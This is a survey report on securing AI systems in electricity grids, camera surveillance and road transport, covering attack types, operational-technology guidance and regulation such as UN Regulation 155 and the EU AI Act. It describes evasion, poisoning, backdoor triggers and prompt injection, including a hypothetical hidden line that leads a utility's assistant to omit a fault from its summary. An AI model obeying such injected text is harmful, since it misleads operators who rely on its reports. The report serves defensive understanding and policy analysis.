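# Cybersecurity of AI systems in energy, surveillance and transport

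## AI in power grids, camera networks and transport, and how it fails

Electricity companies, police forces, road authorities and carmakers use machine-learning models, which are programs that learn rules from data, for jobs that affect public safety. Grid operators use them to forecast demand, police to pick faces out of a crowd, and robotaxi companies to detect pedestrians in camera images. Securing these systems requires the usual protection of computers and networks, as well as defenses against attackers who alter only what a model receives or learns from. The models also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them, which makes attacks harder to recognize, since a bad forecast looks much the same in the control room whatever caused it.

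### What the models do

A power grid has to match generation to demand at every moment, so grid operators forecast both. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) balances the grid in Great Britain. Its *Energy Forecasting Strategy*, a 2025 consultation draft, describes forecasts that range from real time to years ahead and are also used to calculate other quantities, such as power flows, so an error in a forecast can affect those calculations too. NESO has adopted machine learning to forecast solar output, according to The Energyst's *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m*. Hydro-Québec in Canada began using deep neural networks (models with many layers of adjustable weights) for load forecasting in October 2023, after five years of research, the business site Verdict reported.

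American utilities are doing similar things. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of trade reporting, covers a partnership between the utility Santee Cooper and Google on AI-driven forecasting, and a New York audit of utilities' AI use that cited a risk in "growing dependency". Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, writes that utilities use AI to decide which equipment to maintain first, as well as to forecast demand. Uneven output and the difficulty of auditing it keep them from using AI more widely. One expert told her that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or done, or why. This is also a security problem, because a utility that cannot retrace a bad recommendation will struggle to tell an attack from an ordinary mistake.

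Assistants for control-room operators are at an earlier stage. NESO's *The Volta programme* describes work with Tapestry, an energy project at Alphabet's innovation lab X, to bring AI into the British control room. Its aims include better dispatch decisions (which plants run, and when) and tools for comparing scenarios and their risks. NESO calls this an innovation programme, so it is better read as a plan than as a description of how the control room works now.

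AI tools for grid planners are also on the way. R&D World's *As U.S. power demand surges, Brookhaven taps AWS* describes GridSearch, a Brookhaven National Laboratory tool that screens thousands of possible connection points for large new loads such as data centres. Its model learns directly how grid layout, demand and consumption are related, whereas older software solves the physics again for each scenario. The laboratory claims speed-ups of up to a thousandfold. Walton (2026), in *Machine Learning Curves*, reports that the Texas grid operator ERCOT is working with MIT on machine learning for the same kind of planning. POWER Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* lists a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" for local distribution networks among the research projects that the US Department of Energy chose in July 2026. Engineers would have time to catch a planning tool's error while it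 is still in a plan, but may have only minutes to catch an error in a control room.

Camera networks use models to detect people and vehicles and to identify them. A detector draws a box around each one. A face-recognition model then converts a person's face into a set of numbers and compares it with the sets for people on a watchlist. If two sets are similar enough, the system raises an alert. The operator chooses the threshold, and loosening it means fewer missed people but more false alarms. Number-plate readers find the plate, read the characters and look them up. London's Metropolitan Police runs live facial recognition in public places, and Flock Safety supplies networked number-plate cameras to American police departments. Carroll, in *Strengthening AI Critical Infrastructure Security with the MIT AI Risk Repository*, gives face recognition at government buildings as a typical use.

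The most important distinction among AI systems on the roads is whether a person is driving. Driver assistance keeps a car in its lane or brakes for an obstacle while a person remains responsible. Waymo's robotaxis carry paying passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. AI also helps time traffic signals. Google's Green Light project, for example, recommends timings to city engineers, who decide whether to adopt them.

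### Operational technology and the Purdue model

Operational technology (OT) is hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, such as substations, signals and pumps, as distinct from the information technology (IT) used in offices. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) definition includes building management, fire control and site access control. A face-recognition camera that opens a door is therefore OT, while one that only alerts a police officer fits the definition less clearly.

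The Purdue model is the usual way to map an operational technology (OT) network. It arranges equipment in levels, from the machinery at the bottom to the head office at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine government agencies including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), maps established and potential uses of AI to these levels.

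| Level | What sits there | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models and for spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | Small predictive models that detect anomalies, balance load or maintain a safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems, operators' screens | Early warning of equipment faults |
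| 3: site-wide supervisory | Production management systems, historians (stores of past readings) | Maintenance predictions, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Corporate IT | Language models and agents for office workflow; analysis of OT and IT data for signs of intrusion |

Predictive models, which return a number or a label, usually sit at levels 0 to 3. Large language models usually sit at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that the company has exported from the OT network. This split makes sense because engineers can compare a predicted temperature with a limit, but a language model's advice is harder to check and can be wrong while sounding plausible. CISA and its partners write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

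Real systems fit the hierarchy less neatly than the diagram suggests. Some suppliers now build AI into the devices themselves, for example models that predict how grid frequency will move, and these devices may need an internet connection to work. A controller near the bottom of the hierarchy would then have an outside connection that the diagram does not show. Some transport systems are also hard to place. A traffic-signal controller belongs at level 1 and a traffic control centre higher up, but a robotaxi combines sensors, models and brakes in one vehicle, with no operator to check a prediction before the vehicle acts on it.

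### Attacks, and failure without one

Most of the vocabulary for attacks on models comes from the NIST taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), whose current edition is by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). It sorts attacks by the kind of AI system, the stage at which the attacker acts, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may want to make a predictive system unusable, extract private information from it, or make it give wrong answers. This last goal, called an integrity violation, is the main worry in infrastructure because the service can appear to run normally during the attack.

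In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained model so that the model gives a wrong output. The altered input is called an adversarial example, such as a stop sign with stickers that a car's classifier labels as a speed limit. A classifier *f* divides all possible images into regions, one for each label. Given an image *x* and a wrong label *t*, the attacker looks for the smallest change *δ* such that *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*. Because an image has so many pixels, slightly changing each one in the direction that favours *t* can move the image into the region for *t* while a person sees the same picture. On a street, the attacker cannot adjust individual pixels and has to use a sticker, a print or a pair of glasses. Physical attacks are therefore much harder than digital ones, since the change also has to keep working as distance, angle and light vary.

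Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. Vassilev and colleagues give an example close to the energy sector, involving detectors that monitor industrial control systems for signs of attack. Engineers often retrain these detectors on fresh operating data as a plant's normal signals shift. An attacker who inserts the right false readings into that data can train the detector to treat a later attack as normal.

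A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Researchers have used sunglasses as the trigger for face recognition. The attacker adds pictures containing the trigger to the training data under a chosen label, and the model learns to associate the two. The model still handles ordinary faces well, so it can pass a test that uses only those. The attacker usually needs access to the training data and, later, someone to present the trigger to the finished system. Outsourced training or a careless model supplier can provide the access to training data.

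Language models, and vision-language models that take images as well as text, receive instructions and data through the same channel. This makes them vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the model wrongly treats text or images from an outsider as instructions. A user can type the injection directly, or a third party can leave it in material that the model will process later. In a hypothetical case, a line hidden in a supplier's maintenance report could lead a utility's assistant to omit a fault from its summary. Researchers have induced general-purpose systems to give false summaries and suppress sources in this way.

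In sensor spoofing, an attacker feeds a sensor a false physical signal. Laser pulses can make a car's lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) detect an obstacle that isn't there, and imitation satellite signals can shift a vehicle's apparent position. The model may then work correctly but on false data. In practice, spoofing can overlap with evasion, because an attacker can shape the false signal to exploit the model as well as the sensor.

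Drift is the loss of accuracy as conditions move away from those in the training data, and it can happen without an attacker. A forecasting model trained on a region's electricity demand before large data centres arrived there will tend to misjudge the load afterwards. Hydro-Québec had a related problem during a heatwave on 22 May 2024. According to Verdict, the older of its two legacy models failed to predict that load would not fall as it typically did, and an operator had to intervene. The failure involved a legacy model, not the newer neural networks, and one bad day does not establish drift, but the incident shows that unusual conditions can cause a forecast to fail without an attack.

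The NIST taxonomy has no separate class for spoofing or drift. Vassilev and colleagues exclude non-adversarial flaws such as inaccuracy and leave attacks on the surrounding computer platform to ordinary cybersecurity. That scope is reasonable for attacks on machine learning, but a utility that used the taxonomy as a complete list of what can go wrong would miss some failures.

### What the attacker knows, and what counts as success

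How worrying a published attack is depends partly on how much knowledge of the model the researchers assumed. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its structure and training data, and can calculate which change to the input will do the most damage. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. They can still probe the model repeatedly, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. They can also train a substitute model, attack that with full knowledge, and try the result on the target, which often works because different models learn similar decision boundaries. Gray-box attacks cover the range in between, where the attacker might know the model's structure but not its weights.

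White-box tests are useful because they show the worst case, but the attacks that are feasible in practice differ by sector. Anyone with enough money can buy a car with driver assistance and experiment on it in private. Very few outsiders can send a thousand queries to a forecasting model inside a grid operator's network, and those who can have already broken in and may have easier ways to do damage.

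Researchers also differ in what they count as a successful attack, often without saying so. Model-level success means fooling the model on single inputs. System-level success means changing what the whole deployed system does so that, for example, a car fails to stop, an operator buys the wrong amount of reserve power, or a wanted person walks through a station without triggering an alert. The two success rates can differ greatly. Suppose a disguise defeats a face matcher in 90% of video frames, and the camera takes thirty frames as the wearer walks by. If the frames were independent, the chance of escaping a match in all thirty would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If the frames are nearly identical, so that the disguise works in all of them or in none, the chance stays close to 90%. The single-frame success rate is not enough to determine which case applies. Some systems also fail after a single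 model error, such as a car that brakes hard on one false detection.

Two cases from outside the three sectors' daily operations show the difference between fooling a model and defeating the whole system. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing web pages that sends uncertain cases to human analysts. Researchers examined 4,600 of those cases and found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by simple means such as cropping, masking and blurring. The images had made the model uncertain, but an analyst could still catch them. In the second case, the whole system failed, although nobody had to calculate a perturbation *δ*. Federal prosecutors said in 2022 that a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the checks of ID.me, an identity-checking service with face recognition, in a $2.5 million benefits fraud.

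### Three views on protection

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do. Some want every sector to follow a common framework, a single set of security practices for AI, because the same weaknesses recur wherever models are deployed. Others want separate rules for each sector, because a blackout, a wrongful arrest and a collision differ in how fast they unfold, whom they hurt and what can be done in time. A third group would focus on the networks, devices, suppliers and independent checks around the model, and on the fallback, the simpler automatic or manual operation that takes over when an AI component fails or operators no longer trust it.

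Much of the disagreement is about facts. People disagree about whether an attack that fools a model in a laboratory changes what a grid, a camera network or a car does in service, and whether a defence that works in one sector works in the next or has to be rebuilt. They also disagree about whether real intruders target the model at all, when a stolen password or a supplier's software update would work as well, and about how much of the harm would remain if nobody attacked.

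## The case for one security framework across sectors

The case for a common framework rests on similarities between attacks in different sectors. Detectors in street cameras and in cars both give each possible person a confidence score and ignore anything that scores below a threshold. Wearing a pattern that lowers this score can hide a person from a street camera, and the same kind of attack on the score can hide a pedestrian from a car. Attackers can also poison models in similar ways wherever engineers retrain them on recent operating data, whether the data describe electricity demand or traffic. Supporters argue that if these weaknesses come from the way models learn, sectors can share the methods for finding them and most of the precautions against them.

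The field already shares a vocabulary across sectors. NIST's taxonomy of attacks is not divided by sector, and in November 2026 NIST (2026) kept that approach in a new draft taxonomy centred on AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The agency wants the draft to provide a "common language" for later standards. However, a shared name for an attack does not mean that the same printed pattern would fool both a camera and a car, because the car's distance from the pattern changes and the car may also have lidar. The shared vocabulary is therefore a stronger argument for sharing test methods than for sharing test results.

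The second reason for a single framework is the concentration of suppliers. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) describe AI spreading into energy, transport and communications together, driven by investment in a handful of private companies. They warned in 2024 about a similar concentration among cloud providers, and they think several large outages since then have proved them right. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats that they still struggle with. They advise building in safeguards now, before changing course becomes too expensive.

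A supplier that sells one model to a grid company and a transit agency can bring the same flaw into both. Under a common framework, the supplier would answer one set of security questions, and a small customer could rely on answers that larger customers had already forced it to give. But operators that follow the framework and buy the same approved model can still all fail together, which engineers call a common-mode failure.

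Small operators also have the most to gain from rules written by others. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji et al., 2024) reports on a June 2024 workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held with people from government, research, industry and five infrastructure sectors. It found that differences in resources, both between and within sectors, strongly affected operators' prospects of adopting AI and managing its risks. One participant compared responsibility for AI risk to a "hot potato" that senior executives toss to one another. The report recommends that operators share staff, best practices and product vetting, which is easier if they are checking for roughly the same things. These findings come from a single workshop, held with funding from Microsoft, that included energy but not transport, so they are better evidence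 that the problem exists than of how large it is.

Operators also have no established way to warn each other about attacks on AI systems. Crichton and colleagues found good channels for ordinary cyberattacks but no equivalent for AI, and suggested a single analysis centre for all sectors. NIST now plans to extend its general incident response guide to cover attacks on AI systems, and may add a part on misuse and malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. That addition would suit infrastructure, where an attack can at first look like misuse or a malfunction.

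### How the frameworks work

In 2023 ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, published an early example of a shared framework. It has three layers: general security for the computers and networks that host AI, risks specific to AI, and each sector's own practices. For a model that forecasts electricity demand, general security would include who can log in to the server. The AI-specific layer would include where the training data came from and whether anyone could have tampered with it. The sector layer would include the effect of a wrong forecast on the grid. A police force or a carmaker could use the first two layers with few changes but would need a different third one.

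In December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies published guidance that covers AI in OT in any sector. Its four principles are in roughly the order an operator would need them.

The first is to understand AI. Operators should learn how models fail, including through drift and false alarms. They should also agree with the AI developer, the equipment supplier and any contractor who connects the parts on who is responsible for what. The agencies also worry that staff will forget how to run equipment by hand. They suggest training people to check a model's output against an independent source, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

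The second principle is to consider whether AI suits the job, since an established tool may do it with less complexity. For operators that go ahead, most of the advice concerns data and suppliers. The agencies want contracts to require suppliers to disclose what AI is in a product and where the model is hosted, and to report signs that the model can give improper advice. Operators should also ask whether the product can run on site without a constant internet connection, and should keep the ability to switch AI features off. Where a model needs OT data, the agencies prefer designs in which the OT network pushes the data out, so that the model has no standing connection into that network.

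The third principle is governance and testing. Operators should include AI in their existing audits and risk assessments, and test it first on test equipment, then on more realistic systems that are not in service, and only then in production. The fourth is monitoring and preparing for failure. Operators should log the model's inputs and outputs, set safe limits, keep people involved in important decisions, and plan how to bypass the AI if it goes wrong. The agencies state that all of the guidance is voluntary.

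NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0, which many organisations already use, is a voluntary list of security outcomes under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. A "community profile" ranks these outcomes for a particular setting. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) does this for AI in organisations of any kind. This preliminary draft from NIST, known as the Cyber AI Profile, is meant to give organisations a "consistent and common approach" without replacing the frameworks they have. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first area is about protecting the models in this report's three sectors.

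The draft has a table for each of the six functions. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, each table lists considerations in the three areas and a proposed priority from 1 to 3 for each security outcome. Betancourt (2026), in *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance*, gives the example from the Govern function that teams should know which business outcomes rely on AI, and be able to assess its decisions and respond to its errors. A grid operator might list the purchases of reserve power that depend on a forecast, and a police force might list the decisions to stop someone that begin with a face match. The recommendation is the same in both cases, but each organisation has to work out for itself how to apply it.

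Betancourt describes the profile as voluntary for most organisations and a set of considerations with no particular requirements. But according to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, regulators and plaintiffs may come to use it as a benchmark for whether a company took reasonable care. That would give careful operators some protection, but it would also pressure small ones to document compliance with a long list written for everybody. NIST took comments until 30 January 2026 to prepare a fuller public draft.

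The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems in its European Standard EN 304 223. The requirements are grouped under thirteen principles that cover a system from design to disposal. The standard was developed from an earlier ETSI specification, TS 104 223, which CISA and its partners list among the leading technical standards for operators to evaluate. An assessor can check a supplier against these requirements more easily than against a principle such as "understand AI". The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory, whereas the EU AI Act is binding law.

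### Projects that test shared defences

Written rules leave open whether one technical defence can serve several sectors. Two European research projects are trying to build such defences.

cPAID is a project to develop a cloud-based defence against both evasion and poisoning. CORDIS's *Cloud-based, platform-agnostic defence framework for AI applications*, an entry in the EU's database of research projects, describes the design as "platform-agnostic", meaning that it should work with whatever software the customer already has. The researchers plan to combine several methods. One is adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked examples as well as ordinary ones. Another is feature reduction, which cuts the number of inputs that a model uses and so leaves an attacker fewer to alter. They also plan to test AI systems in real-life settings and to write guidelines that could lead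 to certification. Certification would help small operators most, since they could buy a certified product without having to judge the defences themselves. Running the defence in the cloud could be awkward in a substation, though, given that CISA and its partners advise operators to ask for products that work on site.

GuardAI deals with models that run on or near the device that collects the data, such as a drone. KIOS, a research centre at the University of Cyprus, describes the project's three test settings: surveillance drones, the analytics inside 5G mobile networks, and connected autonomous vehicles. For the drones, the researchers consider attacks that use stickers on real objects as well as attacks that change image pixels. The vehicle tests include lidar jamming, and the 5G tests include evasion attacks and attempts to recover a model's training data.

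The planned defences overlap only in part. For both drones and vehicles, the researchers intend to combine different sensors and pool information from several machines, so that an attacker who fools one camera would still have to get past the others. KIOS names the same software component in both settings. The 5G setting lacks that component, and the plan there is to clean the incoming data and train separate models to detect attacks. This suggests that a defence may carry over between sectors when the inputs are similar, as with a drone and a car that both use cameras and lidar. A grid forecast uses streams of measurements, which are closer to the 5G case, but none of GuardAI's three settings is a power grid.

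The CORDIS and KIOS descriptions set out aims, methods and test settings but report no results, so the two projects are not yet evidence that a shared defence works.

### The objection that general principles are too vague

The main objection to a common framework is that it may not tell operators what to do. Crichton and colleagues found that organisations were often unsure how to apply NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a broader guide to trustworthy AI, alongside the CSF. They also found that some uses of AI suit common rules better than others. Every sector has office computers, so a tool that scans security logs does much the same job at a bank and a water company. But forecasting power demand has little in common with detecting financial fraud, so a common approach to managing their risks is harder to apply.

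A worked example in the nine-agency guidance shows the difficulty. A fictional company considers a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The agencies set numerical targets, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and limit the data to 80% of network bandwidth. They require only that false alarms be "rare". They omit what a security engineer would want most, which is a limit on how many failures the model may miss and a test of whether someone could cause wrong predictions by altering the readings.

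It would be hard to set one acceptable false-alarm rate for all sectors. Suppose a company has 100 generators, checks each one daily and sees five real failures a year. A model that raises a false alarm on 1% of checks would produce about 365 false alarms a year, or 73 for every real failure. The company might accept that if each alarm took a technician ten minutes to dismiss. A robotaxi that braked unnecessarily on 1% of its camera frames, at thirty frames a second, would brake about every three seconds. CISA and its partners rightly tell operators to compare false alarms with the rate of real events, but the acceptable ratio depends on the machine.

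The agencies acknowledge that timing requirements vary significantly by sector, that each sector has its own safe states and procedures, and that current international AI standards are mostly written for IT settings. A two-second delay that would only annoy someone using an AI office assistant could make a model useless for controlling a machine.

Supporters of a common framework reply that the solution is to keep it and add a sector layer, as ENISA did. Crichton and colleagues lean the same way, calling for a unified approach to AI risk with guidance tailored and prioritized for smaller operators and those with unusual needs. On this view, the common part would supply definitions, supplier questions and testing methods, and each sector would add its own limits on error and delay and its own fallback.

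NIST has begun work on a shared framework. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note published in April, proposes a version of the AI Risk Management Framework for infrastructure. It aims to reconcile definitions so that sectors can work together, and to help operators state requirements that suppliers can act on. It also puts more weight than general AI guidance does on predictable behaviour and safe failure. Its examples include a plant-monitoring system that engineers have hardened against adversarial inputs and watch for conditions outside those in which they verified it, and a vehicle with several kinds of sensor and a simple backup controller. Sheh and Stanley ask readers to report contradictions in existing guidance and gaps in practical advice.

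ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) names energy, water and transportation among the sectors the NIST profile is for. The profile would therefore be narrower than a framework for all AI but much wider than rules for one industry. A railway and a gas network would each still have to work out their own figures.

The work is also at an early stage. NIST's AI topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed the profile as a concept note when NIST updated it on 30 September 2026. No public draft appears to have followed. NIST is also revising the framework on which the profile is based, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, so that framework may change.

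The US Department of Energy showed that a profile can be written for a single sector when it released one for cloud computing in the energy industry on 1 December 2026. The profile is voluntary and follows the CSF 2.0, with the detail written for energy companies. An AI profile could follow the same method, though this one is not about AI. Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* (2026), a consultancy's guide for electricity companies, calls it a careful reference for OT. The guide also notes that the department mentions NERC CIP, the mandatory cybersecurity standards for the North American bulk power system, only once. Companies bound by those standards must therefore work out for themselves how the voluntary advice fits with them.

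## The case for separate rules in each sector

Grid companies in North America already follow binding security standards, and carmakers in Europe cannot sell a new model without a cybersecurity approval. People who favour separate rules would extend these requirements to cover AI instead of adding a general framework on top of them. They argue that the sectors differ in how quickly an error causes harm, who has access to the model's input, what counts as a safe response, and who is responsible for the result.

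The three sectors differ in how much time people have to check a model's output and in whether they can suspend operations if they stop trusting it. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres every second, so nobody can review its pedestrian detections before it acts on them. A police officer who gets a face-match alert can compare the person with the photograph before stopping anyone. Grid operators fall in between. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) requires transmission operators to assess the state of their network at least every 30 minutes. That gives them time to question a forecast, but not to stop a fault that spreads in seconds. If staff stop trusting the model, a robotaxi can usually pull over and a police force can switch off its cameras temporarily, but a grid operator has to keep the power on while it investigates.

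Attackers' access differs just as much between sectors. Anyone can put a sticker on a road sign, but an attacker usually has to break into a network or a meter to alter grid measurements. A rule requiring every operator to test its models against printed patterns would suit carmakers but waste the time of companies that forecast electricity demand.

Some sectors also have regulators who know the equipment and can refuse approval or punish violations. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, argues in *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure* (2023) for existing sector rules over "wholesale requirements" for AI. It bases this on what happened after the US government gave infrastructure operators voluntary cybersecurity guidance, including NIST's first framework, in 2013 and 2014. A decade later, the sectors still had no common minimum set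 of practices, and those with a history of security regulation, such as electricity, had made the most progress.

That comparison is better evidence for binding rules than for separate ones, since a single binding rule covering every sector might have worked as well. But MITRE also notes that the 2013 policy gave the agencies responsible for each sector no new legal powers. They could compel compliance only with powers they already had.

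### Road vehicles and aircraft

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of selling a car in the countries that apply it. In the European Union it has covered new vehicle types since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024. A manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, showing that it has a system for managing cyber risk from design to the end of a vehicle's life. The manufacturer then applies for approval of each vehicle type. The approval authority checks the risk assessment, tests a sample of the protections, and must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not dealt with the risks. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year.

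A pedestrian detector is part of the vehicle, so this assessment covers it. The regulation's 2020 list of threats includes forged satellite-navigation messages but not adversarial examples. The regulation defines cybersecurity in terms of threats to a vehicle's electrical and electronic components. An attacker who puts stickers on a stop sign never touches the car, so this kind of attack fits the definition poorly.

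Carmakers commonly use the standard ISO/SAE 21434 for the engineering behind the approval. For each part worth protecting, engineers describe the possible damage, the threat that could cause it and the steps an attacker would take. They rate how severe the damage would be for safety, money, operation and privacy, and how feasible the attack is, then combine the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5. For the detector, the damage might be a failure to brake and the threat a printed pattern. The method can cover this case, but the engineers have to find out for themselves whether the pattern still works at 40 metres in the rain.

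ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals with AI in road vehicles. It covers unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate model outputs, design errors or hardware faults, and calls for a reasoned argument from manufacturers, with evidence, that the AI is safe enough. An attack on a vehicle's model can still be left uncovered, because ISO/PAS 8800 is mainly about failure rather than attackers and the security standard written for cars has little on AI.

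The United States does not apply Regulation 155. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, so Waymo's American robotaxis do not need approval under the regulation.

Aviation regulators are trying to turn general AI law into rules for their own sector. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded to the EU AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would carry this general framework into the rules for each area of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still described the specifications as a proposal, alongside a new June draft of its guidance.

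EASA classifies AI by its relationship to the people using it. Level 0 AI gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision, level 1 assists a person, level 2 acts under human oversight, and level 3 may operate with little or no intervention. Applicants would have to describe the intended task and its limits, show how they chose and protected the training data, and test normal, abnormal and extreme conditions. They would also have to explain how they will detect drift and cyber threats in service. The work required would depend on how much people rely on the output, and a tool might need no qualification if someone fully and independently checks its results. That rule suits aviation because the industry already has formal ways to check a tool's results. A police force buying a face-matching system under the same rule would first have to define what counts as an independent check.

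### Electricity

In the United States, a federal commission approves NERC's mandatory standards, and penalties for violating them can exceed $1 million a day. Some standards cover operations, such as the 30-minute assessment and the certification of control-room staff. The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover security and require companies to sort their systems by impact, control access to them, manage changes, report incidents and deal with supplier risk.

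The CIP standards also apply only to equipment whose loss or misuse would harm the bulk power system within 15 minutes. A model inside the software that dispatches power plants could easily meet that test, but a model that forecasts tomorrow's demand may not, even if its errors lead operators to buy too little reserve power. For covered systems, the rules protect the computer that runs a model but do not require anyone to test whether plausible false readings can cause the model to make errors.

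Two NERC documents discuss AI, but neither creates a mandatory requirement. One is a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, which the American Public Power Association reported on. The other, *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, was submitted to the US Department of Energy after the October 2023 executive order on AI and concentrates on the potential benefits for reliability.

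Europe has separate rules for electricity too. In March 2024, three months before the AI Act, the EU adopted the European Commission's *network code on sector-specific rules for cybersecurity aspects of cross-border electricity flows* (2024). The code covers the risk that a cyberattack in one country may disturb the supply in another, which a single company's audit could miss.

### Face recognition

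Surveillance has good tests but a weaker regulator. ISO/IEC 30107 covers presentation attacks, in which someone shows the camera a fake such as a photograph or a mask. Its main security measure is the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER), which a laboratory calculates separately for each type of fake:

APCER = (fakes of that type accepted as genuine) / (fakes of that type presented)

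A second rate counts genuine people whom the system wrongly flags as fakes. Separate figures for each type of fake matter because an average can hide a weakness. If a system rejects all of 100 printed photographs but accepts 5 of 10 silicone masks, it has accepted only 4.5% of the fakes overall but half of the masks. The standard also includes metrics for attempts to avoid recognition, which is the more likely aim of someone on a police watchlist.

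ISO/IEC 30107 covers attacks presented to the camera but not injection attacks, in which an attacker feeds false video into the system behind the camera. The European specification CEN/TS 18099, published in 2024, sets out how to evaluate defences against injection attacks. It concentrates on systems that enrol people or verify a claimed identity, such as a bank's app, so it fits a network of street cameras less well.

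Neither document sets a maximum error rate for police use or gives anyone the power to ban a camera that performs poorly. That limit has to come from a purchase contract or a law.

### One duty and three routes in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the best test of whether a general law can treat the sectors alike. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. INNOQ's *High-Risk AI Systems* summarises this as resilience to errors, inconsistencies and adversarial attacks. Article 15 lists poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate. The Act applies this single duty to the three sectors in different ways.

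| AI system | Place in the Act | Who checks it before use | When Article 15 applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety components in road traffic and electricity supply | Annex III, point 2 | The provider | From 2 December 2027 |
| Remote biometric identification | Annex III, point 1 | The provider if it has fully applied recognised standards, otherwise an outside body | From 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components in cars and aircraft | Annex I, Section B | The vehicle or aviation authority | Not directly; new sector rules must take its requirements into account |

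How the Act treats an AI system used in grids or traffic depends on whether the system is a "safety component". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, defines this as a component that serves to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for efficiency, convenience or performance do not count unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A model that trips a circuit breaker to protect a line looks like a safety component. A load forecast is harder to classify, because reserve power usually covers its errors but a large error on a cold evening could contribute to a blackout. A tool that recommends traffic signal timings to city engineers is similarly hard to classify.

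According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does not affect whether a use is on the list of high-risk uses. A provider may still claim an exemption if, for example, the system does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A control-room assistant that gathers weather reports might therefore be exempt, while one whose ranking of faults shapes the operator's safety decisions might not. A provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification by splitting one system into several modules, because the Commission would assess them together.

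For cameras, the Act's high-risk category depends on whether the system identifies people at a distance. *Annex III* includes remote biometric identification but excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be. The European Commission gives examples on its help site for the Act. Stadium cameras that compare faces with a database after an incident fit the high-risk description. A face-recognition gate that admits staff to critical electricity infrastructure does not, even though fooling it could let an intruder into a substation. Software that follows a suspect between cameras by clothing and body outline is also outside this category, because it does not use biometric data. The Act separately prohibits most live face recognition by police in public places.

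These boundaries make sense for protecting people from being identified, but they are less useful as a guide to security. The Commission gives the example of thermal cameras that warn train drivers of people on the track. It does not class them as high-risk because they detect people without identifying them. Yet a person the camera missed would be in more danger than someone a stadium system misidentified. Rail rules may cover that hazard, but the biometric category does not.

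Most of the Act, including Article 15, does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, because Article 2(2) limits how the Act applies to products covered by Section B of Annex I. Since 27 July 2026 the Commission has had to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new AI rules under the vehicle and aviation laws. Until such rules exist, a European carmaker's main security obligation is still Regulation 155, whose list of threats dates from 2020.

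The July amendment postponed the duties for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products under Annex I from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly, and a provider can keep selling new units of an unchanged model. This gives a utility or its supplier a reason to leave a weak model unchanged. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities, which would include police face recognition, have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

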